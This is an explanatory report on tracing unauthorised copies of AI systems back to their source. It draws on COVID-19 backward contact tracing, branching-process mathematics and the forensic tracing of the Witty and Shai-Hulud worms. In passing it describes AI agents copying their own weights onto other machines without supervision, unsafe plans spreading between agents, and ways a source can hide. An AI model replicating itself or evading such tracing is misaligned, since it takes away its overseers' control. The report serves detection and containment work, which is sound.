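# Backward tracing to the source of clustered AI copies

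## AI copies, cascades and the two directions of tracing

In contact tracing, health workers start from a known case of a disease and look for the people connected to it by infection. Forward tracing looks for people the case may have infected. Backward tracing looks for whoever infected the case, and then for the other people that person infected. When copies of an AI system turn up where nobody authorised them, an investigator can likewise trace forward to what each copy went on to make, or backward to what they all came from.

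In an invented example, a company that rents out servers finds the same AI model running on five of its machines, A to E, over one week. The machines are under five customer names, and none of the customers answers the company's emails.

A forward search starts at each machine and checks its outbound activity for leads to further copies, such as uploading a very large file, logging in to other machines or renting new ones. Suppose the search establishes that machine A installed the model on D and E, and that the five machines have made no other copies. The search then ends without finding any copies the company didn't already know about.

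A backward search traces where each copy came from. Machines A, B and C each downloaded the model from the same online storage folder, and the folder's access log lists fourteen downloads. Three of these were by A, B and C, and the other eleven are leads to copies that nobody had detected. The forward search could not have found those copies because none of the five machines made them.

Most of the gain comes from that last step, tracing forward from the folder. *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice*, a pilot study in the Netherlands, likewise defines backward tracing as finding the source case and then tracing forward from it, and treats it as an addition to ordinary forward tracing.

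The example also shows why "cluster" and "cascade" need separate meanings. A cascade is all the copies that descend from one starting point. Machine A and the two it installed make up one cascade, while B and C are each a cascade of one. A cluster is a group of detected copies close enough in time, place or behaviour to suggest a shared source, so the company has one cluster and three cascades. Epidemiologists make the same distinction. In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) study diseases that enter a population from outside and then die out, and note that a cluster of cases may contain several unconnected chains of infection. An investigator who treats the five machines as a single cascade will search them for a common first copy that doesn't exist.

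### How an AI system gets copied

In this report, a copy is any running AI system that a person or another AI system makes from an existing one. An instance is a single running system with its own context (the text it is working from), tools and host machine. An instance can be copied in three ways, each of which leaves records with different parties.

One way to copy an AI is to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking its developer. The weights need other software to run, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have done this in experiments, but a person with a stolen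 password can also copy a model to another machine. Records of the copying are kept in different places. The developer may have a log of who opened the file, a storage service may have a log of downloads, and a hosting company should know which account rented the machine and how much data arrived on it.

Another way to copy an agent is to copy its instructions and memory files without moving the weights. OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that runs on its owner's computer. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes it as using a model such as Claude or Gemini as its backbone. A folder of text files makes one OpenClaw agent different from another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists these files as operating instructions, a persona, a name, and a long-term memory of preferences and decisions. The software gives their contents to the model on every turn. If someone copies the folder to a second computer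 and connects it to the same model, there are two agents with the same character and the same memories up to that moment. The owner's computer holds the files and perhaps some trace of who took them. The company that hosts the model repeatedly receives the text of those files, so its logs, if it keeps them, could show two accounts sending identical memories.

The last way is to start more sessions of a hosted model, which requires no file copying. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a claim by the developer of Kimi K2.5 that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. The vendor has a record of which account opened which session, but outsiders have very little information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that people affected by such an agent can see the harm but cannot identify the session or account behind it. Sessions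 also end, and a backward search through ended sessions can rely only on records. *How to Count AIs* opens with an imagined criminal investigation in which some of the agents involved shut down months before the police arrived.

### What an investigator can do at the source

The source of a cluster is the originating instance, compromised account or leaked set of weights it came from. What an investigator can do next depends heavily on the type of source.

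An originating instance is a running system that made the copies. Whoever controls its machine can stop it, which prevents it from making more. The copies it has already made keep running, so the investigator still has to find them, starting from the instance's logs.

A compromised account is one somebody has taken over and used to open sessions or rent machines. The vendor or hosting company can suspend it. If all the copies were sessions of a hosted model under that account, suspension ends them all at once, which is about the best outcome backward tracing can achieve. Suspension doesn't stop copies that run on machines elsewhere with their own weights.

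Leaked weights are the hard case because nobody can take back a file that has been downloaded. An investigator can close the leak by deleting the folder or revoking the password, and can learn from the logs who received the file. But each of the fourteen downloaders in the example can still start a new cascade at any time, on hardware that no vendor controls. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that there is "no single off switch" once replicating agents leave the infrastructure they started on. There is also no single way to stop people who hold the weights and mean to keep running them.

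A source can also have its own source. Somebody must have filled that storage folder, perhaps through a compromised account at the developer, in which case the investigator has to trace back another step.

When two sets of copied weights are identical, investigators can tell which came first only from timestamps and transfer logs. Epidemiologists face a milder form of this problem. Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, note that health workers often struggle to tell who infected whom, so a backward search may end at a group of cases instead of one primary case. They propose tracing forward from every member of the group.

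### How much copying, and how unevenly

Whether going backward is worth the trouble depends on two numbers.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case produces, or of new copies that one copy makes. If ten copies make eight more between them, R is 0.8. R does not show how evenly the new cases or copies are distributed. *Fast Response to Superspreading*, an article about COVID-19, compares two groups of ten people, one in which each person infects one other and one in which a single person infects ten others and the rest infect nobody. R is 1 in both groups.

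The group with one prolific spreader is an extreme case of superspreading, the pattern in which most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. The dispersion parameter, k, measures how uneven the spread is, and a small k means it is very uneven. Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen (2023), in *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*, give a k of 0.1 to 0.2 for the virus that causes COVID-19, which means about 10–20% of infected people caused about 80% of new infections. For influenza, where data are scarce, they report values near or above 1.

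To see what k does to copies, take 100 of them with an R of 0.8, so that they can expect to make 80 more. The distribution that epidemiologists commonly use for such counts, the negative binomial, gives these averages:

| Among 100 copies, R = 0.8 | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that make no others | 80 | 56 |
| Copies that make five or more | 5 | 2 |
| Share of the new copies that come from those prolific few | 67% | 13% |

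When k is 0.1, a new copy picked at random most likely came from one of about five prolific parents, and an investigator who finds that parent can trace at least four siblings from it. This is roughly why *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2020) found backward tracing far more effective than forward tracing where contacts are uneven. When k is 1, finding the parent usually leads to fewer siblings.

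The critical threshold is an R of 1, below which every cascade eventually stops. With an R of 0.8, one founding copy leads on average to 0.8 copies in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after, then 0.51, for a total of 5 across all generations, including the founder. With an R of 0.5, the total is 2. These totals are also averages, and uneven copying makes actual cascades vary widely in size. At an R of 0.8 and a k of 0.1, four founders in five make no copies. The remaining cascades average about 21 copies, including the founder, which brings the overall mean to 5. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large disease outbreaks can likewise happen with R below 1 if some people transmit much more than others.

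A cluster of twenty copies is therefore weak evidence that R has passed 1. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith encountered this problem in records of human monkeypox from the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, for which they estimate R at 0.30 and k at about 0.33. They warn that analysts who leave superspreading out of the calculation will mistake an ordinary large chain for a sign that the virus has adapted to people.

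They also explain why a count of cases cannot reveal R. An unknown share of monkeypox patients caught the virus from animals rather than other people, so the twentyfold rise in reported incidence after the late 1970s could have come from more transmission between people or more infections from animals. Leaked weights are a similar outside source of AI copies. If the number of detected copies doubles, the copies may have become better at copying themselves, or more people may have found the folder of leaked weights. An investigator has to trace some copies back to their source to know which.

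Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, works out the mathematics of such a supply for AI agents that make successors. Unauthorised copies that each leave fewer than one successor on average can persist for as long as something keeps adding new ones, and their expected number can grow without limit if the supply grows. If R, the average number of successors per copy, is 0.8 and a source adds ten copies every generation, the population settles at about 50. If defenders delete 45 of those but miss the source, about 45 copies are running again ten generations later. If they shut the source and delete nothing, the expected number falls to 40, then 32, and drops below one after 18 generations. The model assumes that R stays constant and that the source can be shut. The second assumption is doubtful for leaked weights, because closing the leak only stops new people from getting the file.

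### An inference from two other fields

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies backward contact tracing to AI copies. The case for using it this way is inferred from epidemiology and computer forensics, neither of which was developed for AI copies.

Some recent work applies ideas from epidemiology to AI agents. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe how one agent's unsafe plan could pass to others through messages and shared files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to tracing by grouping infected agents into lineages according to the seed agent from which each infection descends. In both, though, text spreads between agents that are already running and changes their behaviour. Copying creates a new agent and leaves different records.

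The method of working backward comes from forensics. *Minos* (2026) automates a backward search through a computer system's event records, stopping when it reaches the attacker's first way in or when several rounds in a row add nothing new. The closest published relative is probably *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), which presents Origin, a tool for tracing security incidents in applications that use AI agents. Its developers tried it on eight attack incidents across five applications, and it worked on all eight. Linking an observed agent to the account responsible for its model calls, a problem Chocron and colleagues call agent attribution, is also a step back towards a source. These searches explain one attack or identify one account. An epidemiologist would then trace forward from the source to look for unreported cases, but nobody has yet tried this with AI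 copies.

How much backward tracing would yield depends on k, and there seems to be no estimate of k for AI copies. One leak with hundreds of downloaders would make k small. If each agent instead started about the same number of helpers, k would be large, and a backward search would find about as many other copies as a forward one but take more work.

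## COVID-19: why tracing back to the source finds more cases

A short calculation gives the gain from a backward search at a given k. Epidemiologists did this calculation for COVID-19, built simulations around it, and then tried backward tracing on real patients, with mixed results. Below, a case's parent is the person who infected it, its children are the people it infected, and its siblings are its parent's other children.

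### One step back

If one of ten infected people infects six others, two infect one person each, and seven infect nobody, the ten cases lead to eight new ones, so R is 0.8. A tracer who picks one of the ten at random and traces forward will find 0.8 new cases on average.

Suppose the tracer instead starts from one of the eight new cases and looks back. Six of the eight lead to the person who infected six people, and from there the tracer finds five siblings. The other two lead to parents with no other children. The average over the eight starting points is 30/8, or 3.75 siblings, nearly five times what the forward search found. The tracer didn't need to know in advance who the prolific spreader was, because that person had more children and so more trails led back to them.

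To get the general result, let p(x) be the proportion of cases that infect exactly x others. A parent with x children supplies x of the new cases, so the probability that a randomly picked new case has such a parent is x·p(x)/R, where dividing by R makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parent of a randomly picked new case therefore has, on average, a number of children equal to the average of x² divided by R.

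For any distribution, the average of x² equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k has a variance of R + R²/k, which gives:

average number of the parent's children = (R + R²/k + R²) / R = 1 + R(1 + 1/k)

The 1 is the case the tracer started from. The backward search therefore has R(1 + 1/k) siblings to find, and the forward search has R children. The ratio of siblings to children is 1 + 1/k, which depends only on how uneven the spread is.

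| k, with R = 0.8 | Siblings a backward search finds | Children a forward search finds | Ratio | Chance that the parent infected five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 11 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 13% |
| Very large | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1% |

Endo and colleagues, whose paper sets out this derivation, give the percentages for k between 0.1 and 0.5. The other two come from the same formula. In the bottom row, cases differ only by chance in how many people they infect, and forward and backward tracing each find 0.8 cases. Doing both still finds more cases than tracing forward alone, but the backward search has no advantage to offset the extra work of finding the parent.

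The derivation assumes that every new case is equally likely to be detected and that the tracer finds the parent and all its children. Missed siblings lower the yield in proportion. Uneven detection could lower it more, because if a prolific parent's children tend to go undetected, fewer of them can be traced back to that parent. The same would hold for AI copies, since the algebra isn't specific to viruses, and one skilled operator might hide a hundred copies using the same method.

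### From cases found to infections prevented

Endo and colleagues estimate that, for values of R and k that fit COVID-19, the parent has typically caused 3 to 10 times as many infections as a case chosen at random. Finding those infections doesn't prevent them, so the researchers also modeled how many later infections a health service could stop.

Endo and colleagues use a branching model, in which the number of people each case infects is drawn independently from the same distribution. The model starts when the health service identifies a patient from their symptoms. Endo and colleagues assume that tracing then comes too late to stop this patient, and the others infected by the same source, from infecting more people. Tracers can still quarantine the people this group infected. Endo and colleagues measure success by the share of infections that this prevents in the next generation. Tracers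 have to be quick, since the typical interval between generations is 4 to 6 days, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's press statement *Backward contact tracing could help double the effectiveness of test & trace* (2020).

In one example from the range tested, R is 1.2 and k is 0.2, so the patient has 7.2 siblings on average. The example also assumes that 10% of siblings come to light anyway through their own symptoms, that tracers identify the parent 80% of the time, and that they trace half the children of anyone they have identified.

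With forward tracing alone, tracers know about the patient and 0.7 siblings, so they look for the children of 1.7 people. With backward tracing as well, they know about 46% of the siblings, or 3.3 people, so they look for the children of 4.3 people. Each of these people has the same expected number of children, so the number of infections prevented also rises by a factor of 2.5. Across the settings Endo and colleagues tried, the factor was 2 to 3.

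The ratio 1 + 1/k is 6 in this example, so more than half of the theoretical advantage is lost, because some of the siblings would have been found without tracing and tracers never find most of the others. The absolute effect is also modest. Even if quarantine works perfectly, forward tracing alone prevents about 10% of the infections in the later generation, and combining it with backward tracing prevents about 26%.

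The relative improvement was similar at k = 0.2 and k = 0.5, but the number of infections prevented differed. Backward tracing averted two to three times as many at k = 0.1 as at k = 0.5, because there were more siblings to find. It also took more work, since each extra sibling needs their own forward trace. Endo and colleagues expect this effort to grow in proportion to the benefit, in addition to the work of finding the siblings.

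### Two biases in a network

The branching model treats the number of people a case infects as a random draw, but that number depends partly on how many people the case meets. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* accounts for this by placing people in a network of contacts, and finds that a backward search benefits from two biases.

One is the friendship paradox, the observation that your friends have more friends than you do on average, because people with many friends appear on many lists of friends. An infection also travels along contacts, and the probability that a random contact leads to a particular person is proportional to how many contacts that person has. Someone with 30 contacts is three times as likely to be reached this way as someone with 10. This bias helps the virus spread, since it reaches well-connected people early.

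The other bias, derived above, is that well-connected people who catch the virus also infect more people, so more trails lead back to them. Together, the two biases make the probability that backward tracing reaches someone with n contacts proportional to n(n − 1), or roughly n². The person with 30 contacts is now nearly ten times as likely to be found as the person with 10.

When tracers can't tell who infected whom, the paper proposes pooling the contact lists of all known cases and isolating whoever appears most often. Someone who infected many people will appear on many of their lists, so the method finds people about as well connected as the actual infectors without needing to know the direction of any infection. It works for places too, because a gathering where many people were infected appears in many of their histories. An investigator of AI copies could likewise pool the download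 addresses, accounts and machines that appear in the copies' logs.

The paper tests this in simulated epidemics. In a network of 250,000 people whose numbers of contacts varied widely, tracing at least half of each detected case's contacts cut the peak of infections by more than 70%. The paper also uses the real contacts of 567 Danish university students, recorded by their phones. The number of contacts varied much less among these students. Isolating detected cases alone lowered the peak by about 15%, and tracing their contacts as well lowered it by about 50%. The paper concludes that backward tracing is "profoundly more effective" than forward tracing.

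### The critique of the simulations

Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, dispute that conclusion. They accept the n² bias and call it an important result, but object to how the simulations used it to estimate infections prevented.

According to Juul and Strogatz, the simulations ran an epidemic to its end, recorded who had infected whom, and only then applied tracing. Whenever someone was isolated, the simulation deleted all of that person's descendants from the record, as though none of them would now catch the disease. But many of them had other infected contacts and could have caught it from one of them a few days later. The method therefore counts some infections as prevented when they would only have happened later or through someone else.

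Juul and Strogatz simulated the tracing and the epidemic at the same time on the same type of network. Each isolation prevented about two infections if people were equally infectious throughout their illness, and about one if infectiousness peaked around the start of symptoms, as it does in COVID-19. The original estimate was about 20. To check that the order of events caused the difference, they also ran their own model the original way, with the epidemic first and tracing second, and got 24.

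Backward tracing did slightly better when infectiousness was constant, but forward tracing did slightly better with the COVID-like pattern. Both differences were under 2% of the roughly 94,000 people who caught the disease in each simulation. Backward tracing also no longer did better in a network where people had fairly similar numbers of contacts, as the theory predicts.

The original simulations never released anyone from quarantine, including people who had never caught the disease, which protected those people for the rest of the epidemic. Juul and Strogatz also corrected this by releasing uninfected people after four days. With that change, isolating only known cases prevented 1.72 infections per isolation, and contact tracing prevented 1.54.

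This is a serious problem for the claim that backward tracing is profoundly more effective, but less of a problem for the general case for backward tracing. In Juul and Strogatz's comparison, a backward trace isolates the parent but doesn't look for the parent's other children. Finding those children provides most of the gain in Endo and colleagues' model. Juul and Strogatz say that backward tracing could still be valuable for uncovering new branches to trace forward, but leave open how efficient that would be. They also point out that Endo and colleagues did not consider how infectiousness changes over time.

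The size of the overestimate probably depends on how common the disease is. Nearly four in ten people caught it in these simulations, so someone who avoided infection from one contact often had another infected contact. When infections are rare, second routes of infection should be rare too, and breaking a chain of transmission should prevent most of the cases that would have followed. For AI copies, a second route would be another source of the same weights. Deleting a copy prevents its descendants only if the people or agents that would have made them can't get the weights elsewhere.

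### Leuven and Rotterdam

The best field evidence for backward tracing comes from the Belgian city of Leuven. Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19*, studied a testing and tracing programme for about 33,000 students. Tracers normally asked infected people whom they had met since two days before their symptoms or positive test, which is roughly when people become contagious. The Leuven tracers went back seven days, to cover the time when the person had probably caught the virus. They asked every contact from that period to get tested, even those without symptoms.

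Between February and May 2021, 659 infected students named 1,608 contacts from the standard window and another 788 from only the extra five days. Of the standard contacts, 17.2% tested positive. The rate among the extra contacts was 14.6%, more than double the 6.5% among students who came for a test because they felt ill. Tracers therefore found 42% more cases by using the longer window.

Most of the additional cases seem to have been siblings. Parents should have developed symptoms about five days before the student who named them, but the dates didn't fit that pattern. So tracers seem to have reached the siblings directly, without first identifying the parent, because people who catch a virus at the same party often know each other. This makes backward tracing considerably easier than the two-step search in the models.

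The 42% increase can't be compared directly with the larger ratios of 3 to 11, because it measures the gain over a programme that was already finding part of the cluster by accident. The standard window already catches some parents and siblings, since housemates and friends meet repeatedly. Raymenants and colleagues also left out contacts who had already tested positive, almost a quarter of all the contacts that students named.

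Tracers found the extra cases 1.8 days later in their infection on average, when they had 28% less of their potential to infect others remaining. Raymenants and colleagues used a branching model to follow the contacts of contacts, and estimate that the longer window would find 55% more cases and prevent 38% more infections, but would require tracing 78% more contacts and running 67% more tests. The participants were young, mostly unvaccinated and living under moderate restrictions, and the study could not measure the effect on R.

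A pilot study in Rotterdam during the same months, *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice*, found no new cases. It started with 7,448 people who had tested positive. Nearly half named a likely source whom the health service already had on record. Another 979 named a possible source who seemed to be new, and a specially trained team followed these up.

The team found that 431 of the 979 leads had a source on record after all. In 333 cases the patient could name a place but not a person, and in most of the rest either the patient refused permission or the team couldn't reach the source. The remaining 62 patients named 133 possible sources between them. More than half of these sources had had no symptoms, and the team excluded them because it couldn't work out when they would have been infectious. Only four sources qualified for further tracing, and all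 four tested negative. Following up each patient took a tracer about one extra working day.

In *Letter to the editor*, Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024) of the UK Health Security Agency argue that the pilot's circumstances and design explain its result. The Netherlands was in partial lockdown, so most infections happened in households, workplaces and schools, where people knew about each other's illness and got tested. The Alpha variant, which was dominant at the time, spread less unevenly than the original virus. The pilot team also excluded people without symptoms and places where people's names were not known, although including them were two of the most likely ways to find new cases. In *Authors’ response*, Boelsums and Buskermolen (2024) agree that backward tracing may do better when spread is uneven, cases are few and there is no lockdown. They defend leaving out places because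 contacts in a supermarket or on a train would have been hard to identify.

The Alpha variant can't explain the difference between the two cities, because it was dominant in Leuven too. The design of the searches is a more likely explanation. Leuven tested everyone the patient had met in the relevant week, while Rotterdam needed a named person with symptoms before it could trace further. Restrictions on social life may also have mattered, and the two studies don't separate these causes.

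Rotterdam also shows that even a perfect search finds nothing new if it leads back to a source investigators already know about, however many cases that source has caused. The formula counts all the siblings, including those already on record.

### Japan's cluster-based approach

Japan used backward tracing nationally from the early months of the pandemic. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, officials traced the close contacts of each new case, as other countries did, and also compared the past activities of several infected people to find a common source. They then monitored others who had been in contact with that source. Endo and colleagues note that interviewers collected contact history for the 14 days before symptoms began.

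The common source could be a place or an event, so officials could make progress without knowing who had brought the virus there. In *Clusters of Coronavirus Disease in Communities, Japan, January–April 2020*, Furuse, Sando and colleagues (2020) examined 3,184 cases and found 61 clusters, each with at least five cases from the same venue or event. They could identify a probable first case for only 22 of the clusters, and for none of the clusters that arose from infections within hospitals. Nine of these 22 people had no symptoms when they passed the virus on, though some fell ill soon afterwards.

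Comparing clusters also taught officials what kinds of places produced them. Many clusters involved singing, exercise or conversation in bars. According to *Japan's Cluster-based Approach*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the early investigations led to the advice to avoid the "3Cs": closed spaces, crowded places and close-contact settings. People could follow this advice even if no tracer had reached them. Similarly, an investigator who found that several clusters of AI copies had started from one kind of misconfigured server could warn everyone who runs that kind of server.

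The number of infections that backward tracing prevented is harder to estimate. Furuse and colleagues counted clusters regardless of how officials found them, so the total of 61 does not measure what backward tracing added. Identifying clusters also depended on interviews, in which some patients forgot their contacts or would not disclose them. Among cases that arose within Japan, 39% had no link to any known case.

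If the number of those unlinked cases rose in a region, the ministry took this as a sign that the virus was spreading there undetected, and tightened its response. The same indicator could work for AI copies, because a growing share of copies with no traceable origin would suggest that investigators were missing a source.

Imamura, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of forward contact tracing and backward source investigation*, reviewed 8,627 cases from January 2020 to February 2022 in Yamagata, a prefecture in northern Japan. People whom health centres had traced and asked to stay at home had 38% lower odds of starting transmission in a new setting than people who sought testing themselves, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways. The health centres traced both forward and backward, and the study doesn't separate the two, so it supports tracing in general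 more than backward tracing in particular.

Tracing also needs staff, and Japan ran short. Reuters' *Tokyo revises contact tracing strategy, narrows to higher-risk cases* (2021) reports that in January 2021, during a third wave of infections, Tokyo told its health centres to prioritise people at higher risk. Neighbouring Kanagawa Prefecture restricted tracing almost entirely to the people most prone to complications and left most other cases to a phone app (The Japan Times, 2021). Fraser and colleagues conclude more generally that backward tracing works best before and after a wave, when there are few cases.

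### When every cascade dies out

We would also expect few cases at a time when R is below 1 and new infections keep arriving from outside. Each arrival, or introduction, starts a new cascade. Tracing backward helps in a different way here, because an investigator can hope to trace an entire cascade and then go one step further back, to whatever keeps starting new ones.

Each child of the founding case starts a cascade of the same kind, so the average cascade size T satisfies T = 1 + R·T, which gives T = 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.8, the average is 5 cases, as found earlier, whatever the value of k.

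The variation around that average does depend on k. It comes partly from differences between the children's cascades, which contribute R times the variance V of a single cascade. The rest comes from differences in the number of children, whose variance is R(1 + R/k), multiplied by the square of the average cascade. So:

V = R·V + R(1 + R/k)/(1 − R)²

V = R(1 + R/k)/(1 − R)³

At R = 0.8 and a very large k, V is 100 and the standard deviation is 10 cases. At the same R and k = 0.1, V is 900 and the standard deviation is 30 cases. Both standard deviations are large compared with the average of 5 cases.

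A detected case is more likely to belong to a large cascade than to a small one, because large ones contain more cases. This is the bias from the start of the section, applied to whole cascades. At R = 0.8, a case picked at random is on average four steps from its founder. With k = 0.1, each step back reveals a parent and an average of 8.8 siblings, and each sibling heads a branch that averages 5 cases, so each step adds 45 cases. Four steps add 180, and the detected case and its descendants add another 5, so the average case belongs to a cascade of 185, even though the average cascade has 5.

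Following all the descendants of that case forward would find only 4 others. Tracing back to the founder and then forward through every branch would find 184. With a very large k, the second figure falls to 24, still six times as many as the forward search finds. The bottom row of the table shows no advantage, but it covers only a single step back. An investigator who can keep going back finds more cases even when spread is uniform, though the trace can fail at each extra step.

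Tracing back past the founder leads to the source of the introductions. If the source makes ten introductions a week and R is 0.8, new cases settle at 50 a week, by the same arithmetic as in Cadotte's model. Forward tracing that lowers R to 0.6 cuts the average cascade to 2.5 cases and the weekly number to 25. Stopping half of the introductions would also cut the weekly number to 25, and closing the source would prevent new cascades.

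Uneven spread makes it hard to judge from case counts whether the source has closed. When k is 0.1, the cascades from one week's ten introductions add up to 50 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 95. In about one week in nine, none of the ten founders infects anyone. An investigator who shut down the wrong account just before such a week might well think the source had closed.

Closing the right source doesn't stop the cascades already under way. If a generation takes a week, they still produce about 200 cases before they end. Lowering R to 0.6 but leaving the source open would produce more cases than that within seven weeks, and new cases would keep coming at 25 a week. Doing both would leave about 75 cases to come.

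## Two computer worms traced to their starting points

COVID-19 tracers relied on patients' memories. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, leaves evidence that investigators can examine afterwards. They traced the Witty worm of 2004 to a single machine and the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 to a single account.

### Witty and the unused addresses

Witty appeared on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time, and infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. It attacked security software and could infect a machine with a single packet of data. Each infected machine then sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

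Many of those addresses had no computer using them. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, and the University of Wisconsin each ran a "network telescope", which records whatever arrives at a large block of unused addresses. Each block covered 1/256 of all addresses, so about one Witty packet in 256 was sent to it.

Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, used these packets to work out what the infected machines had done, including what they sent elsewhere. Their method depends on how Witty chose its addresses. It used a pseudo-random number generator, which is a formula that turns each number into the next:

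next number = (214,013 × current number + 2,531,011) mod 2³²

The numbers look random, but anyone who knows one of them can calculate all the later ones, and can run the formula in reverse to get the earlier ones.

Each packet exposed part of this sequence. Witty built the destination address from the first 16 bits of two consecutive numbers, and the destination port from the first 16 bits of the next. Kumar and colleagues tried all 65,536 possible values for the hidden 16 bits of the first number. For each packet, exactly one value produced the bits seen from the next two numbers, so one packet was enough to recover the generator's complete state.

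The sequence sometimes broke off. After every 20,000 packets, Witty tried to open a disk and overwrite part of it. If the disk opened, Witty restarted its generator from the number of milliseconds since the machine had booted. Kumar and colleagues found these new starting values by looking for candidates that rose in step with real time. They could then list every packet an infected machine had sent.

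When a new machine showed up at the telescope, they could search the lists for a packet sent to it in the previous ten seconds. The chance that two infected machines had both contacted it in that time was about 1%, so a match very likely identified the parent.

Kumar and colleagues found the first machine in a different way. They checked each source's packets against the generator's sequence and found one source whose packets never fitted it. This machine sent only to addresses whose second half repeated the first half, and its packets were all the same length, while Witty varied the length. It appeared near the start of the outbreak but not before. They concluded that the machine was running a separate program for launching the worm, and called the machine Patient Zero. They gave its address, which belonged to a European internet provider, to law enforcement.

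An address identifies an internet connection, which may not be the attacker's own. Kumar and colleagues point out that attackers can hide behind a chain of compromised machines, and that Witty's author made a mistake by leaving the launch program running. A search for machines running Witty itself would have missed Patient Zero. Someone who starts a cluster of AI copies might similarly use an account that runs none of them.

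### Two first victims or a hundred?

Kumar and colleagues also tried to establish which machines Patient Zero had infected directly. Of the 135 infected machines at one US military site, 110 appeared at the telescope within ten seconds of the worm's release. Random scanning of single addresses could not have spread the worm so fast, so they concluded that the attacker had a list of vulnerable machines. They suspected someone with inside knowledge of the company that made the security software.

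Errata Security (2014) accepts the identification of Patient Zero but disputes that there was a list. Witty could also infect systems that monitor a whole network and read packets addressed to any machine on it. A system that monitors 65,536 addresses is 65,536 times as likely to receive the worm as a machine with one address. The Army ran many such systems, which would explain the fast start without a list.

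The evidence for this comes from the bytes Witty used to pad its packets. It made each packet at least 768 bytes long by adding whatever was in the machine's memory. Patient Zero's packets were only 647 bytes long, so each machine it infected had to add at least 121 bytes of its own, and all the descendants of that machine passed those bytes on. A hundred direct infections should have produced about a hundred different sets of bytes, but Errata Security found only two. It traced 95% of the later infections through one of the two machines that added them, and 80% through a single machine in the third generation.

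Kumar and colleagues had considered the monitoring explanation and rejected it, because many of the military machines began sending packets before any worm packet had reached their block of addresses. But according to Errata Security, the Army managed monitoring systems at many bases through that one block. If so, the packets that infected those systems could have been addressed to other parts of the Army's network, which the researchers' test did not cover.

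The leftover bytes seem to be the better evidence, since they record descent directly and the list is inferred from timing. Whether the attacker needed a list also affects who an investigator would suspect, because an attacker who didn't need one didn't need inside knowledge of the site. Copied AI agents could carry a similar mark if each copy's memory files include text that its parent wrote.

Kumar and colleagues could do this reconstruction because they had the worm's code, its random number generator was simple, and its random targets included unused addresses. They acknowledge that a cryptographically strong generator with a well-chosen key would make this kind of analysis much harder. A worm that finds its targets in the files of infected machines, or has an AI model choose them, might never send anything to a network telescope.

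### Random moonwalks

Xie, Sekar and colleagues, in *Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks*, propose a method that doesn't require the worm's code. It uses a log of which computer contacted which, and when. A walk through the log has three steps:

1. Pick a connection at random.
2. Go to the computer that made the connection, and list the connections it had received within a fixed period beforehand.
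3. Pick one of those at random and repeat from step 2, until there are no earlier connections or the walk reaches a maximum length.

After many walks, the investigator counts how often the walks crossed each connection. A worm spreads in a widening tree, so most of its connections are near the bottom, and walks that start there converge on the few at the top.

Suppose that in minute 1, computer A infects B. In minute 2, B infects C, D and E. In minute 3, C infects F and G, D infects H, and E infects I and J. The log also contains three ordinary connections: F to I in minute 1, and H to C and J to G in minute 2. If walks look back two minutes at each step and 100 walks start from each of the twelve connections, the average counts are:

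| Connection | Walks that cross it |
|---|---|
| A to B | 800 |
| B to E | 300 |
| B to C | 200 |
| B to D | 200 |
| H to C (ordinary) | 200 |
| Each of the other seven | 100 |

The connection from A to B ranks first by a wide margin, so the investigator would start with A. But the ordinary connection from H to C ties with the one that infected C, because the method cannot distinguish between them when a walk arrives at C. The method therefore produces a list of suspicious connections for someone to check.

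Xie (2005) tested the method in *A Spatiotemporal Event Correlation Approach to Computer Security* by adding artificial worm traffic to a real log from a university network. Only 800 of the roughly 1.5 to 2 million connections had infected a new machine, so 60 connections picked at random would include 0.03 of these on average. The 60 that the walks crossed most often included infecting connections, other worm traffic and some ordinary traffic. Xie and colleagues report that the method works against both fast worms and stealthy ones that hide among ordinary traffic.

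In *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, Xie, Sekar and colleagues typically start walks from only 0.1–1% of the recorded connections. The log should still ideally cover every connection, because a walk may need any connection that reached a suspect machine. It needs to record only addresses and times, not contents.

No single organisation has such a log for the whole internet, so in the same paper's method each network runs walks on its own records. When a walk reaches a connection that came from another participating network, that network continues the walk. The two networks exchange only records of traffic between them, which both already have. According to the paper, results worsen gradually when some networks don't take part.

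It still matters which records are missing. If the log in the example lacked the connection from A to B, the connection from B to E would come first, and the investigator would mistake B for the origin.

### A map without times

Sometimes an investigator knows which machines are infected and how they are linked, but not when each was infected. *Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2009) shows how to choose the most likely source from this information, and how often the choice is right.

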